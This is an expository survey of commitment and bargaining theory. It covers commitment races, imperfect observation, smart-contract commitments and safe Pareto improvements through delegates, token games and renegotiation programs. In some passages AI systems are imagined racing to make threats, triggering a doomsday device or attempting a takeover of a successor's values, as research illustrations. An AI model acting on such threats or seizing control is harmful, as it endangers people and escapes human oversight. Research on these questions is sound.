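The conflict need not be permanent. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that last until they decay at random. The players begin with incompatible offers and agree once one commitment decays. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster.

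With three or more players, the voting rule affects whether commitments cause delay. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), each player declares the least he will accept before someone proposes a division. These declarations hold with a fixed probability and last for one round. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay, and efficient equilibria exist only if there are few enough players and commitments are likely enough to hold. If agreement doesn't have to be unanimous, every equilibrium in which behaviour doesn't depend on past rounds is efficient, because a player who demands too much can be left out. This doesn't help two bargainers, since neither can make a deal without the other.

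People may do better than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of players divide 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other could reject it, leaving the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both could first commit to a minimum share. The refined prediction was that the responder would claim 10 euros and the proposer would not commit. Instead, both committed to about half, and in the late rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement. Without commitments, rejections remained common. The commitments in this experiment never failed, and both players had an obvious target in an even split, which bargainers who measure fairness differently do not have.

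### Commitment races

The first player to commit often gets more, so each has a reason to hurry. Suppose either player can sign a demand for 60 at any moment in a ten-hour day, and letters take an hour to arrive. A player who receives the other's demand before signing his own settles for 40. If both sign before receiving the other's demand, neither gets anything. If Column is equally likely to sign at any time, Row does best to sign at the very start. The letters then cross one time in ten, and Row averages 54. But if Column reasons the same way, both sign at the start and get nothing.

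Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get into this kind of race. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices, which give in to commitments they have learned about and make threats when they expect others to give in. An agent that works out what another will commit to is already in the position of the second player, even if neither has acted yet, so thinking longer about the other agent can be a disadvantage. Both agents would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

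Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Suppose Row and Column divide 100, but Column has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Row 66.7 and Column 33.3. If each has committed to fight for the solution that favours it, their claims add up to 116.7 and they fight, although each believes its claim is fair.

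Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may act on them before they are wise enough. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people today by arguing that a person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system could make one by altering its code and could more easily convince others that it was real. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

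A different reply is that high demands are worth making only when enough opponents give in. In the first example, if more than a third of opponents refuse to yield to 60, it is better to ask for 40. Agents shaped by evolution, or by learning from people, may well have some resistance to exploitation, which would discourage racing to commit. But refusing to yield is also a commitment, and players have the same reason to make it early. An agent that never gives in cannot be exploited, but it can still end up in a fight with another such agent.

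An agent might also avoid thinking about what others will demand until it has settled on a sound policy of its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on the similar idea that an agent can resist influence by committing before it simulates the other agent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a narrower claim, that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

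Two players can make incompatible commitments even when neither knows the other's plans. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. The Center's preferred remedy is to make the conflict less harmful without changing the demands.

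### What the other side can see

Committing first helps only if the other player knows about it. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 how much this can matter. Suppose Row locks in his demand first, and Column observes it perfectly before choosing his own. Row then locks in 60, and Column settles for 40.

Now suppose Column misreads the demand one time in a hundred, and both players expect Row to ask for 40 and Column for 60. If Column sees a demand of 60, he is still sure that Row asked for 40 and concludes that he misread it. He asks for 60 anyway, so Row would get nothing by locking in 60. The split that gives Row 40 and Column 60 is therefore an equilibrium, alongside the one that favours Row, as it would be if they moved simultaneously. Bagwell proved that, in general, the equilibria without randomisation are the same as those of the simultaneous game, as long as any action could produce any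 observation.

In the earlier price duopoly, such errors would eliminate the leader's advantage. A follower who expected a price of 5/7 would stick to his planned reply whatever he saw, and the leader could then gain by charging less. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens answered in 1997 that equilibria with randomisation can restore the advantage. If the leader's choice is slightly unpredictable, the follower has a reason to consider what he sees, and the outcome stays close to the one with perfect observation.

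Poor observation can also cause conflict directly. In *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023), agreement cannot be certain. If it were, the claimant would raise her demand beyond what the responder is willing to accept, and the responder would reject it. Conflict therefore has a positive probability even though the surplus is perfectly divisible and each player knows the other's preferences.

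A related problem arises if Row makes his demand and Column's agent then responds under a contract that Row can't see. Column would rather accept 40 than get nothing, but he could sign a contract that pays the agent only for getting 60. If Row believes Column has signed this contract, he asks for 40, and Column has no reason to change it. If Row believes the agent will accept 40, he asks for 60, and Column does best to let the agent accept. Each belief supports its own equilibrium, and Column can't change Row's belief with a contract that Row never sees.

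Michael Katz found in 1991 that hiring agents under unobservable contracts leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. But these contracts can make a refusal credible even if the player would not carry it out in person. This fits Fershtman and Kalai's later argument that secret delegation can matter when one considers only perfect equilibria.

### Smart contracts and the order of commitment

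Blockchains remove much of this doubt. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Everyone can inspect what it does, and its owner can write it so that he can't change it later. In 2021, Mathias Hall-Andersen and Nikolaj Schwartzbach modelled games in which such a contract removes some of its owner's later moves. The contracts have a fixed order, and an earlier contract can respond to a later one.

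If Row announces his demand first and neither player has a contract, Row asks for 60 and Column settles for 40. If Column can deploy a contract before the bargaining starts, he binds himself to ask for 60, and Row has to settle for 40 even though he still speaks first. If Row can deploy a contract before Column does, he binds himself to ask for 60 whatever contract Column chooses, and gets the larger share again. The larger share therefore goes to the player who commits first by contract, regardless of who announces his demand first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also show that finding the equilibrium becomes computationally intractable as the number of contracts grows.

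A ledger can prevent the problem of crossing letters because it records transactions in a single sequence. A player could use a contract that demands 60 if it is recorded first and 40 if a rival contract is already there. Two players who use this contract never make incompatible demands, but they compete to be recorded first. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, whoever assembles a block of transactions chooses their order, and users can pay for a better position. Being first is worth 20 here, so each player might bid almost that much, and most of the advantage would go to whoever sells the position. The ledger also can't stop a player from committing elsewhere beforehand, which would start the race earlier.

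Daji Landis and Schwartzbach showed in 2023 how a bidder could take over an auction by committing first. Suppose ten identical items are on sale to twelve bidders, each of whom wants one and values it at about 100. Competition pushes the price close to 100, so even the winners gain little. One bidder then deploys a contract that sets out how he will respond to the others. If they bind themselves to cooperate, he takes one item and they draw lots for the other nine, all at a price of almost nothing. If they refuse, he bids competitively.

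Each of the other eleven bidders then has a nine in eleven chance of getting an item nearly free. That chance is worth about 82 on average, so they accept. The seller loses almost all the revenue, and only the bidder who committed first is sure of an item. Landis and Schwartzbach find that the attack can work in first-price and second-price auctions and in the mechanism Ethereum uses to set transaction fees, as long as there are not too many bidders for the items and the bidders' valuations are fairly similar.

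## Safe Pareto improvements through delegates and checkable promises

Bargainers who can't agree on a division may still agree to make conflict less harmful. If two players both lock in demands for 60 and get nothing, each wishes the other had backed down, but both would also have preferred a less harmful conflict. Reducing that harm while leaving the demands unchanged is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the default play would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalised the idea for players who act through delegates.

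### The Demand Game

In their main example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
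| **Aliceland refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so either action with an army gives it a higher payoff than either action without one, whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore arm, and only the four cells at the top left matter. Each country would like to be the only one to demand the desert, but if both demand it, they go to war.

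Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and by default instructs it to do its best for the country. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict them, and even two excellent commissions may both demand. For example, in the equilibrium where both randomise, each demands with probability one quarter, so war breaks out one time in sixteen.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know what happens by default, so they can easily name an outcome they both prefer. Here, a parliament that expects to get the desert, worth 2, would reject an agreement to share it for 1 each. If the parliaments could work out their average payoffs from default play, they could agree on a lottery that gave both more. But Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not put probabilities on what the commissions will do.

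The parliaments can still give new instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army, and to treat the outcome in which both countries demand the desert as if it were a war worth −3. The other payoffs stay as they are in the table. The commissions then face the same four pairs of payoffs as before, so they should demand and refrain in the same cases as before. But the countries' own payoffs are different:

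| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 4 whenever there would have been a war, and loses nothing otherwise. If the commissions play the equilibrium with randomisation, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments can tell that the change is safe without knowing this.

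The pretended loss of 4 is essential. If the commissions gave up their armies but kept the countries' true payoffs, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but a country that would otherwise have got the desert, and a payoff of 2, would be worse off.

The instructions must also be conditional. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could use its own and leave Aliceland with −5.

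### Surrogate goals

Giving a delegate something harmless to fear is an older idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays. The owner could make himself care as much about a worthless sign as he does about the shop, hoping the gang will threaten the sign instead. If it does, he pays as often as before, but if he refuses and the gang carries out its threat, he loses only the sign.

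This requires the two threats to match closely. If the owner gives in less readily over the sign, the gang has reason to go back to threatening the shop. If he gives in more readily, he pays more often than he used to. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as an obstacle, because in most settings at least one side does not know exactly how the two threats compare.

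### Two assumptions about the delegates

The argument for the Demand Game relied on two assumptions about how delegates play. Oesterheld and Conitzer state them for games in general:

1. *Dominated actions don't matter.* If one action always pays a player more than another, his delegate never takes the worse one, and removing it from the game does not change how anyone plays.
2. *Equivalent games are played alike.* Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs, which means multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. If neither game has any dominated actions left, the delegates take corresponding actions in both.

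To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate has a book with one page for every kind of game without dominated actions. The delegate removes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the page for the game that remains, and follows its instructions. Isomorphic games share a page. The two books may differ, so the delegates can still end up at war.

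The dominance assumption fails if delegates can make further commitments or will meet again, since a player may then cooperate even though defecting pays more in the current round. The assumption covers only actions that are *strictly* worse, because if delegates could also drop actions that are sometimes worse and never better, the order of removal could change which game was left.

The isomorphism assumption is easier to doubt, because people often coordinate through names and context, which the payoffs don't include. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that affects play. This protects the theory but makes the assumption harder to apply. A commission that would never risk a real war might freely demand the desert when it knows that nobody will be hurt. The parliaments have to make the pretended loss matter to the commission as much as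 a real war would, for instance by paying its members according to the altered payoffs.

They also have to settle on their commissions before the instructions change. Under the new instructions, a country would do best with a commission that always demanded, because demanding would get it 1 instead of 0 if the other side demanded and 2 instead of 1 if the other side did not. A parliament that can still replace its experts therefore has a reason to appoint more aggressive ones than it would have dared to send with an army.

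### Matching old outcomes with new ones

Oesterheld and Conitzer define an outcome correspondence as a claim about how play in two games is related. For each outcome of the old game, it lists the outcomes the delegates might reach in the new game if they would have reached that outcome in the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a change is an SPI if and only if some correspondence holds for the delegates and matches every old outcome only with new outcomes that are at least as good for every player.

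Matching outcomes in the Demand Game takes two steps. The first drops the dominated actions, which matches the sixteen-cell game with its top left corner. The second renames the actions, which matches that corner with the game the commissions play without armies. Together, the steps match war with two harmless demands, and every other possible outcome with one that has the same payoffs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dominance assumption is enough to establish a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Delegates defect by default, so new instructions only have to be compared with mutual defection. Telling both delegates to cooperate is an SPI because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

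Finding an SPI can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether a game has a nontrivial SPI that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. One can check a proposed SPI quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in all large games. After removing the dominated actions, one has to fit the remaining game back into the original so that every outcome improves or stays as good. This is like looking for a copy of one network inside another, which is also NP-complete. However, the work grows exponentially only with the number of actions that survive, so a large game is manageable if most of its actions are dominated.

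### Making the instructions stable

A parliament might agree to the new instructions and then secretly tell its commission to raise an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prevent this with a program equilibrium like Tennenholtz's, in which the commissions play under the new instructions only if the two countries' programs match.

In the Demand Game, if the two programs don't match, the punishment is to demand with an army. The best reply is to arm and refrain, which gives a payoff of 0. Neither country ever gets less than 0 under the new instructions, so neither gains by submitting a different program. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can be played in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least their individually rational payoff.

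Earlier programs in this literature specified an action or a rule for choosing one. Here a program can also instruct a delegate to play a certain game as well as possible, and the player who writes it doesn't have to know what the delegate will do. This lets players bind themselves to an improvement without first deciding who gets what.

Even a drafting error counts as a mismatch, and both countries then demand with armies and get −3 each. A milder program would return to the default instructions after a mismatch, but Aliceland could then gain by irrevocably ordering its commission to demand with an army. Bobbesia's commission would see the order and refrain, guaranteeing Aliceland a payoff of 2.

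This also shows that the SPI does not get rid of bad equilibria. If Aliceland has given that order and Bobbesia leaves its commission free, neither country can gain by changing its instructions if the other does not change its own. Bobbesia gets 0, and each country would still like to be the first to give the order.

### Promises that others can check

It is hard to verify that a delegate's preferences have been changed. Bobbesia would have to be sure that Aliceland's commission really fears a harmless clash, but it can't observe what the commission's members want. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore use only promises whose breach others can detect by watching what the players do. The players can make these promises without delegates. Courts can enforce the promises, or players may keep them to protect their reputations.

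The simplest promise is to give up certain actions, as in the disarmament games of Deng and Conitzer. Suppose Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the contract. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. By default, Alice adds loopholes no matter which demand she makes, so Bob insists on a simple contract.

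If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a flexible contract. They still have to settle their demands, and the outcome is uncertain, but each of the nine combinations of demands now gives both of them exactly 1 more than before. With the printed payoffs, Bob is indifferent between simple and flexible contracts once the loopholes are gone, so the argument works only if he at least slightly prefers flexible ones.

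Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is again NP-complete. Even checking one proposed promise is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. No fast method is known for that problem, though most researchers think it is easier than NP-complete problems.

### The Seaway Dispute

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's second method is a token game, in which the players choose between actions that mean nothing in themselves. They agree beforehand on what they will do in the real game after each pair of choices.

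In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's established territory, and most of the rest was unclaimed. Each country claims either the full seaway or only the disputed part, and backs its claim with its navy or just announces it:

| | B: full, announced | B: full, navy | B: part, announced | B: part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: full, announced** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
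| **A: full, navy** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **A: part, announced** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A: part, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If only one country claims the other's territory, it provokes international outrage and gets −10. Announcing a claim to the disputed part always gives a country more than claiming the full seaway, with or without a navy, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part, which leaves the four cells at the bottom right. If one country sends its navy and the other only announces its claim, the country that sends its navy gets 5. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

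Suppose each country is confident of getting 5. No agreement on a single plan can satisfy both, because the highest total in the whole table is 7. They can still agree to play this token game:

| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **A writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each country writes its choice on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They then carry out a lottery over the real actions, using a source of randomness that both can see:

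| What they wrote | What they do | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both "announce"** | With probability 0.2, both announce claims to the disputed part. Otherwise both claim the full seaway, and a fair coin decides which of them sends its navy while the other only announces | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only A "navy"** | Both claim the full seaway. A sends its navy and B announces with probability 2/3, and the reverse happens with probability 1/3 | 5, 2 |
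| **Only B "navy"** | The same with the roles reversed | 2, 5 |
| **Both "navy"** | Both claim the disputed part. A fair coin decides whether both announce or both send their navies | −4, −4 |

If only A wrote "navy", for example, A gets 8 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 5, and B gets −1 × 2/3 + 8 × 1/3 = 2.

Each payoff v in the default game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game, so 5 stays 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". It gains 2 − 0.4v, which is zero if it would have got 5 and positive otherwise. In the equilibrium where both countries randomise, each sends its navy with probability 3/13, and its average payoff rises from about 1.54 to about 2.92.

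Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 preprint lists a payoff of −5.5 for the clash, from a lottery with a five in eight chance of fighting. With that payoff, each outcome is still at least as good as its default counterpart, but the token game is not isomorphic to the default game, which would require 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 lowers the chance of fighting to one half, which gives −4.

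When both countries write "navy", they still fight half the time, although they could agree to announce instead and get 2 each. They can't remove the fighting, because they play the token game with their own payoffs. If the clash paid each of them 2, writing "navy" would never be worse than writing "announce" and would sometimes be better, so they would no longer play as they do by default. The commissions in the Demand Game could treat a harmless outcome as harmful, but here the clash has to actually harm the countries.

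This makes the promise hard to keep, because when the coin comes up for war, *both* countries would gain by calling off the war and neither would complain about the breach. If they expect this beforehand, the token game fails for the reason just given. They would need someone else to enforce the agreement, or they would have to hand the decision to something that neither could stop.

Token games also work only when certain outcomes of the original game can be improved. In the Demand Game, Aliceland's payoff of 2 can't rise without a loss to Bobbesia, and neither can its payoff of 0 when Bobbesia gets 2. Both payoffs must therefore stay the same, and a rule of the form mv + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the −3 from war. The Demand Game also has no plan that gives both countries at least 2, so no token game can safely improve on it. A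 token game can safely improve on the Seaway Dispute because claiming the full seaway raises the total payoff to 7, so even the outcome worth 5 and 0 can be improved. When token outcomes can stand for lotteries, a computer can decide quickly whether such an improvement exists.

### Acting on a revealed default

If the players can prove how they would have played, they can promise to replace the bad outcomes with better ones. For example, Aliceland and Bobbesia could promise that if both would have demanded the desert with armies, both will demand it without them, and that if only one would have demanded it, that country gets it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement of this kind exists whenever an inefficient outcome survives the removal of dominated actions, and that it is easy to find.

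Proving one's default is the difficult part. If a player had planned to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, others can look up what he would have done. But a country that is still deliberating will be tempted to say it would have demanded the desert.

Sometimes only one player needs to make the promise. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld reuse the example with slightly different payoffs. Each robot works on project 1 or project 2. Player 1 prefers project 1 and player 2 prefers project 2, but both do better if the robots work together. Robot 1 can also steal some of the resource, and robot 2 can guard it at some loss to both players. By default, robot 1 steals, since stealing always gives player 1 a higher payoff, and robot 2 guards the resource.

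Player 1 now promises that his robot will work on whichever project it would have chosen anyway, but will not steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Player 2's payoffs from the different combinations of projects all rise by 1, so he should choose between the projects as before:

| | By default | After player 1's promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Both on project 1** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Robot 1 on project 1, robot 2 on project 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
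| **Robot 1 on project 2, robot 2 on project 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Both on project 2** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Player 1 can achieve the same with a delegate by forbidding it to steal and telling it to value the new outcomes as it would have valued the old ones.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

A more tempting option for player 1 is to bind his robot to work on project 1 without stealing. Player 2's best reply is to join it and leave the resource unguarded, so player 1 is certain to get 5, the most he could get from the safe improvement. Player 2 gets 3, although he might have got 4 by default.

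Oesterheld calls this problem the justification gap. If a player can choose only between the default and an SPI, the SPI is better whatever he believes about default play. But he usually has many other instructions to choose from, and the definition of an SPI does not imply that it beats any of them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons why player 1 might prefer a safe improvement even when he could try to dictate the outcome. The other player may already be committed to resisting anything that clearly leaves him worse off, as many people are by their sense of fairness and desire for retribution. Or he may resist because he wants a reputation for not giving in to coercion, whereas a reputation for accepting safe improvements would usually help him. Neither reason applies if the other player simply makes the best of whatever he faces, and player 1 then does better by dictating.

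Even players who act together may have to give up something for safety. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the players have three actions each:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| **Row plays c** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Action c is dominated. Suppose that by default the players reach the outcome worth 4 and 0 half the time and the one worth 0 and 4 the other half. Each gets 2 on average but would get 3 if both always played c. No SPI can give them 3 each, because the outcome worth 4 and 0 is already efficient and any change to it would hurt someone. Players who trusted those probabilities would do better to agree on c. Insisting on an improvement in every case makes sense only for players who can't agree on the probabilities or don't trust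 them.

### Players who want different improvements

A game may have several SPIs that favour different players. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia can also replace war with a peaceful outcome in which Aliceland gets the desert, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Both countries prefer this to war, which is worth −3 to each, but only Aliceland prefers it to the original improvement. If each insists on its favourite SPI, they are again making incompatible demands. The players also may not know which SPI they prefer. If one SPI mostly reduces the harm from war and another mostly improves the other outcomes, the players need to know how likely war is to choose between them, and SPIs were meant to avoid the need for such estimates.

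Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty, which they call the SPI selection problem, but argue that a player can benefit without solving it. The player can accept whichever SPI the other player demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. If Bobbesia does this, Aliceland may choose the SPI that suits it, but Bobbesia still gets 0 where it would have got −3. In bargaining games like this one, every SPI that can't be safely improved further eliminates war, so even the most compliant player gains if war was otherwise possible.

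A player loses less by giving way here than in the bargaining games of the previous section, because the players are dividing only the gains from a less damaging conflict. But because Bobbesia complies, Aliceland has no reason to offer it anything better, and if both countries are compliant, they need some way to choose an SPI. A symmetric game may have an obvious symmetric one. Alternatively, the players' programs could renegotiate after a bad outcome, as the next section discusses.

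### Choosing a game for others

The problem of competing demands disappears if one person chooses the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to this case. A principal with his own preferences about the outcomes picks which of several games other people will play. One game is a *safe improvement* on another if its outcome is at least as good by those preferences under every way of playing the games that fits the principal's assumptions. An SPI is the special case in which "at least as good" means at least as good for every player.

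In their example, two drivers could play any of three versions of chicken. The second version removes a dominated action from the first. The third renames the actions in the second and changes every payoff x to 2x + 4, which in this case makes each outcome better for both drivers. A friend of the drivers should therefore choose the third version over the first, even if he has no idea who will swerve.

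The principal may also make other assumptions. For example, suppose a stag hunt is changed so that hunting the stag becomes more attractive to both hunters, while the two equilibria stay the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it plausible that a hunter who would have gone after the stag before will still do so. If the principal only wants both hunters to choose the stag, the new game is a safe improvement for him. It may not be a safe improvement for the hunters, since one of them may now go after the stag alone.

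Safe improvements are hard to verify under arbitrary assumptions. Refuting a claimed improvement takes only one way of playing that fits the assumptions and makes the new game worse, but confirming it requires ruling out every such way. Combining the assumptions step by step, as in the chicken example, is fast but can miss improvements that follow from them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this method misses none for a broad class of assumptions, including the two from the Demand Game and the one about the stag hunt.

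That result makes it easy for Aliceland and Bobbesia to compare the games on a given list, but not to find an improvement, because the number of ways two players could alter their delegates' instructions soon becomes too large to list.

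## Renegotiation programs and the incentive to join a safe improvement

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves every player at least as well off once everyone has adopted it, but a player may still decline to take part. He may fear that the other player will bargain harder against someone willing to make conflict less damaging, or he may hold out for a different improvement.

Players who can make joint commitments can at least join a safe improvement together. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends its token games to players who can also destroy payoffs, transfer them to each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In the paper's experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones.

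DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each player, deciding alone, would want to join a safe improvement. The players submit programs that read each other's code. Unlike the parliaments in the Demand Game, they assign probabilities to what the other side will do and maximise their own expected payoffs.

### The Scheduling Game

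Row and Column want to meet, and each leaves the choice of time to an AI assistant. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Column: slot 1 | Column: slot 2 | Column: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row likes slot 1 best and Column likes slot 2 best. Both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all, but slot 3 is inefficient, because slot 1 gives Column the same payoff and Row a higher one.

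The assistants can read each other's code and still fail to agree. Suppose Row thinks Column may submit the program "slot 1 if the other program is 'always slot 1', otherwise slot 2". This would be a sensible choice for Column. It gets him his favourite slot from anyone who gives way, and it still gets him a meeting with a Row who won't. The table shows how three of Row's programs do against this yielding program and against one that always chooses slot 2:

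| | Column yields to "always slot 1" | Column always chooses slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row yields to "always slot 2"** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Row always chooses slot 2** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

Row can guarantee himself a payoff of 1 by accepting slot 2. He expects more from insisting on slot 1 if he thinks Column will yield with a probability above one third. At 60%, for example, he expects 1.8. If Column is equally optimistic about getting slot 2, both insist and they never meet.

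### Beliefs that may be wrong

DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse such cases using Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's concept of subjective equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program maximises his expected payoff given his belief about the other's program. A Nash equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct. The two insisting programs are a subjective equilibrium, but they are not stable in the sense used so far, because either player would have got 1 instead of 0 by accepting the other's slot.

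DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, whatever program a player was going to submit, he will expect an amended version to do at least as well, provided his beliefs meet certain conditions. Finding only *some* subjective equilibrium in which the players behave well would prove little, because suitable beliefs can justify a great many programs.

This also helps with the justification gap. In the previous section, a player might have done better by dictating the outcome than by improving on a default fixed in advance. Here, he can amend a program that dictates the outcome if he thinks that program is his best choice.

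### How a renegotiation program works

The amended program is called a renegotiation program. It contains the player's default program, which is the one he would otherwise have submitted, and a table that lists a replacement for every outcome of the base game. Each replacement must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces, and at least one must be better for someone. Row's program runs as follows:

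1. Check whether Column's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run Row's default against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up that outcome in both players' tables.
4. If the tables give the same replacement, play Row's part of it.
5. If they give different ones, play Row's part of the outcome from step 2.

Suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both tables replace any failure to meet with slot 3. The defaults would fail to meet, so the programs choose slot 3 and each player gets 1. If Column's default had yielded, step 2 would have produced slot 1. Neither table changes that outcome, so the payoffs would have stayed at 3 and 1.

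When the tables agree, the players get the replacement for the outcome their defaults would have produced, and no replacement is worse for either player. This is true for every pair of defaults, so the change is an SPI. Renegotiation doesn't need the Demand Game's assumption that delegates play equivalent games alike, because the programs work out the original outcome and then improve on it, without playing a second game. Step 2 runs only the defaults, so the programs don't simulate each other forever as long as the defaults halt.

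If the tables disagree, the players lose only the improvement. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, a mismatch between the programs set off a punishment.

Renegotiation doesn't require the players to soften their demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but both propose that if the talks fail, each side will attempt a takeover without using such a device. They still fight, but both prefer this to the doomsday device.

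### Why a player would amend his program

Suppose Row turns the program he was going to submit into the default of a renegotiation program. There are three possibilities:

- Column's program doesn't renegotiate, so Row's program runs its default.
- Column's program renegotiates but its table gives a different replacement, so both play the default outcome.
- The replacements match, and Row gets at least as much as the default outcome would have given him.

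In the first two cases, Row gets the same payoff as he would without the amendment, as long as Column's program treats the amended program exactly like the default inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this, meaning certain that renegotiation "won't be punished". Row's default must likewise treat Column's renegotiation program like the default inside it. The amendment then never hurts Row, whatever Column submits. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that Row renegotiates if the amendment makes no difference to his expected payoff.

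For example, suppose Row thinks there is a 60% chance that Column yields to "always slot 1" and a 40% chance that he insists on slot 2. If half of the Columns who insist would renegotiate to slot 3, the amendment raises Row's expected payoff from 1.8 to 2.

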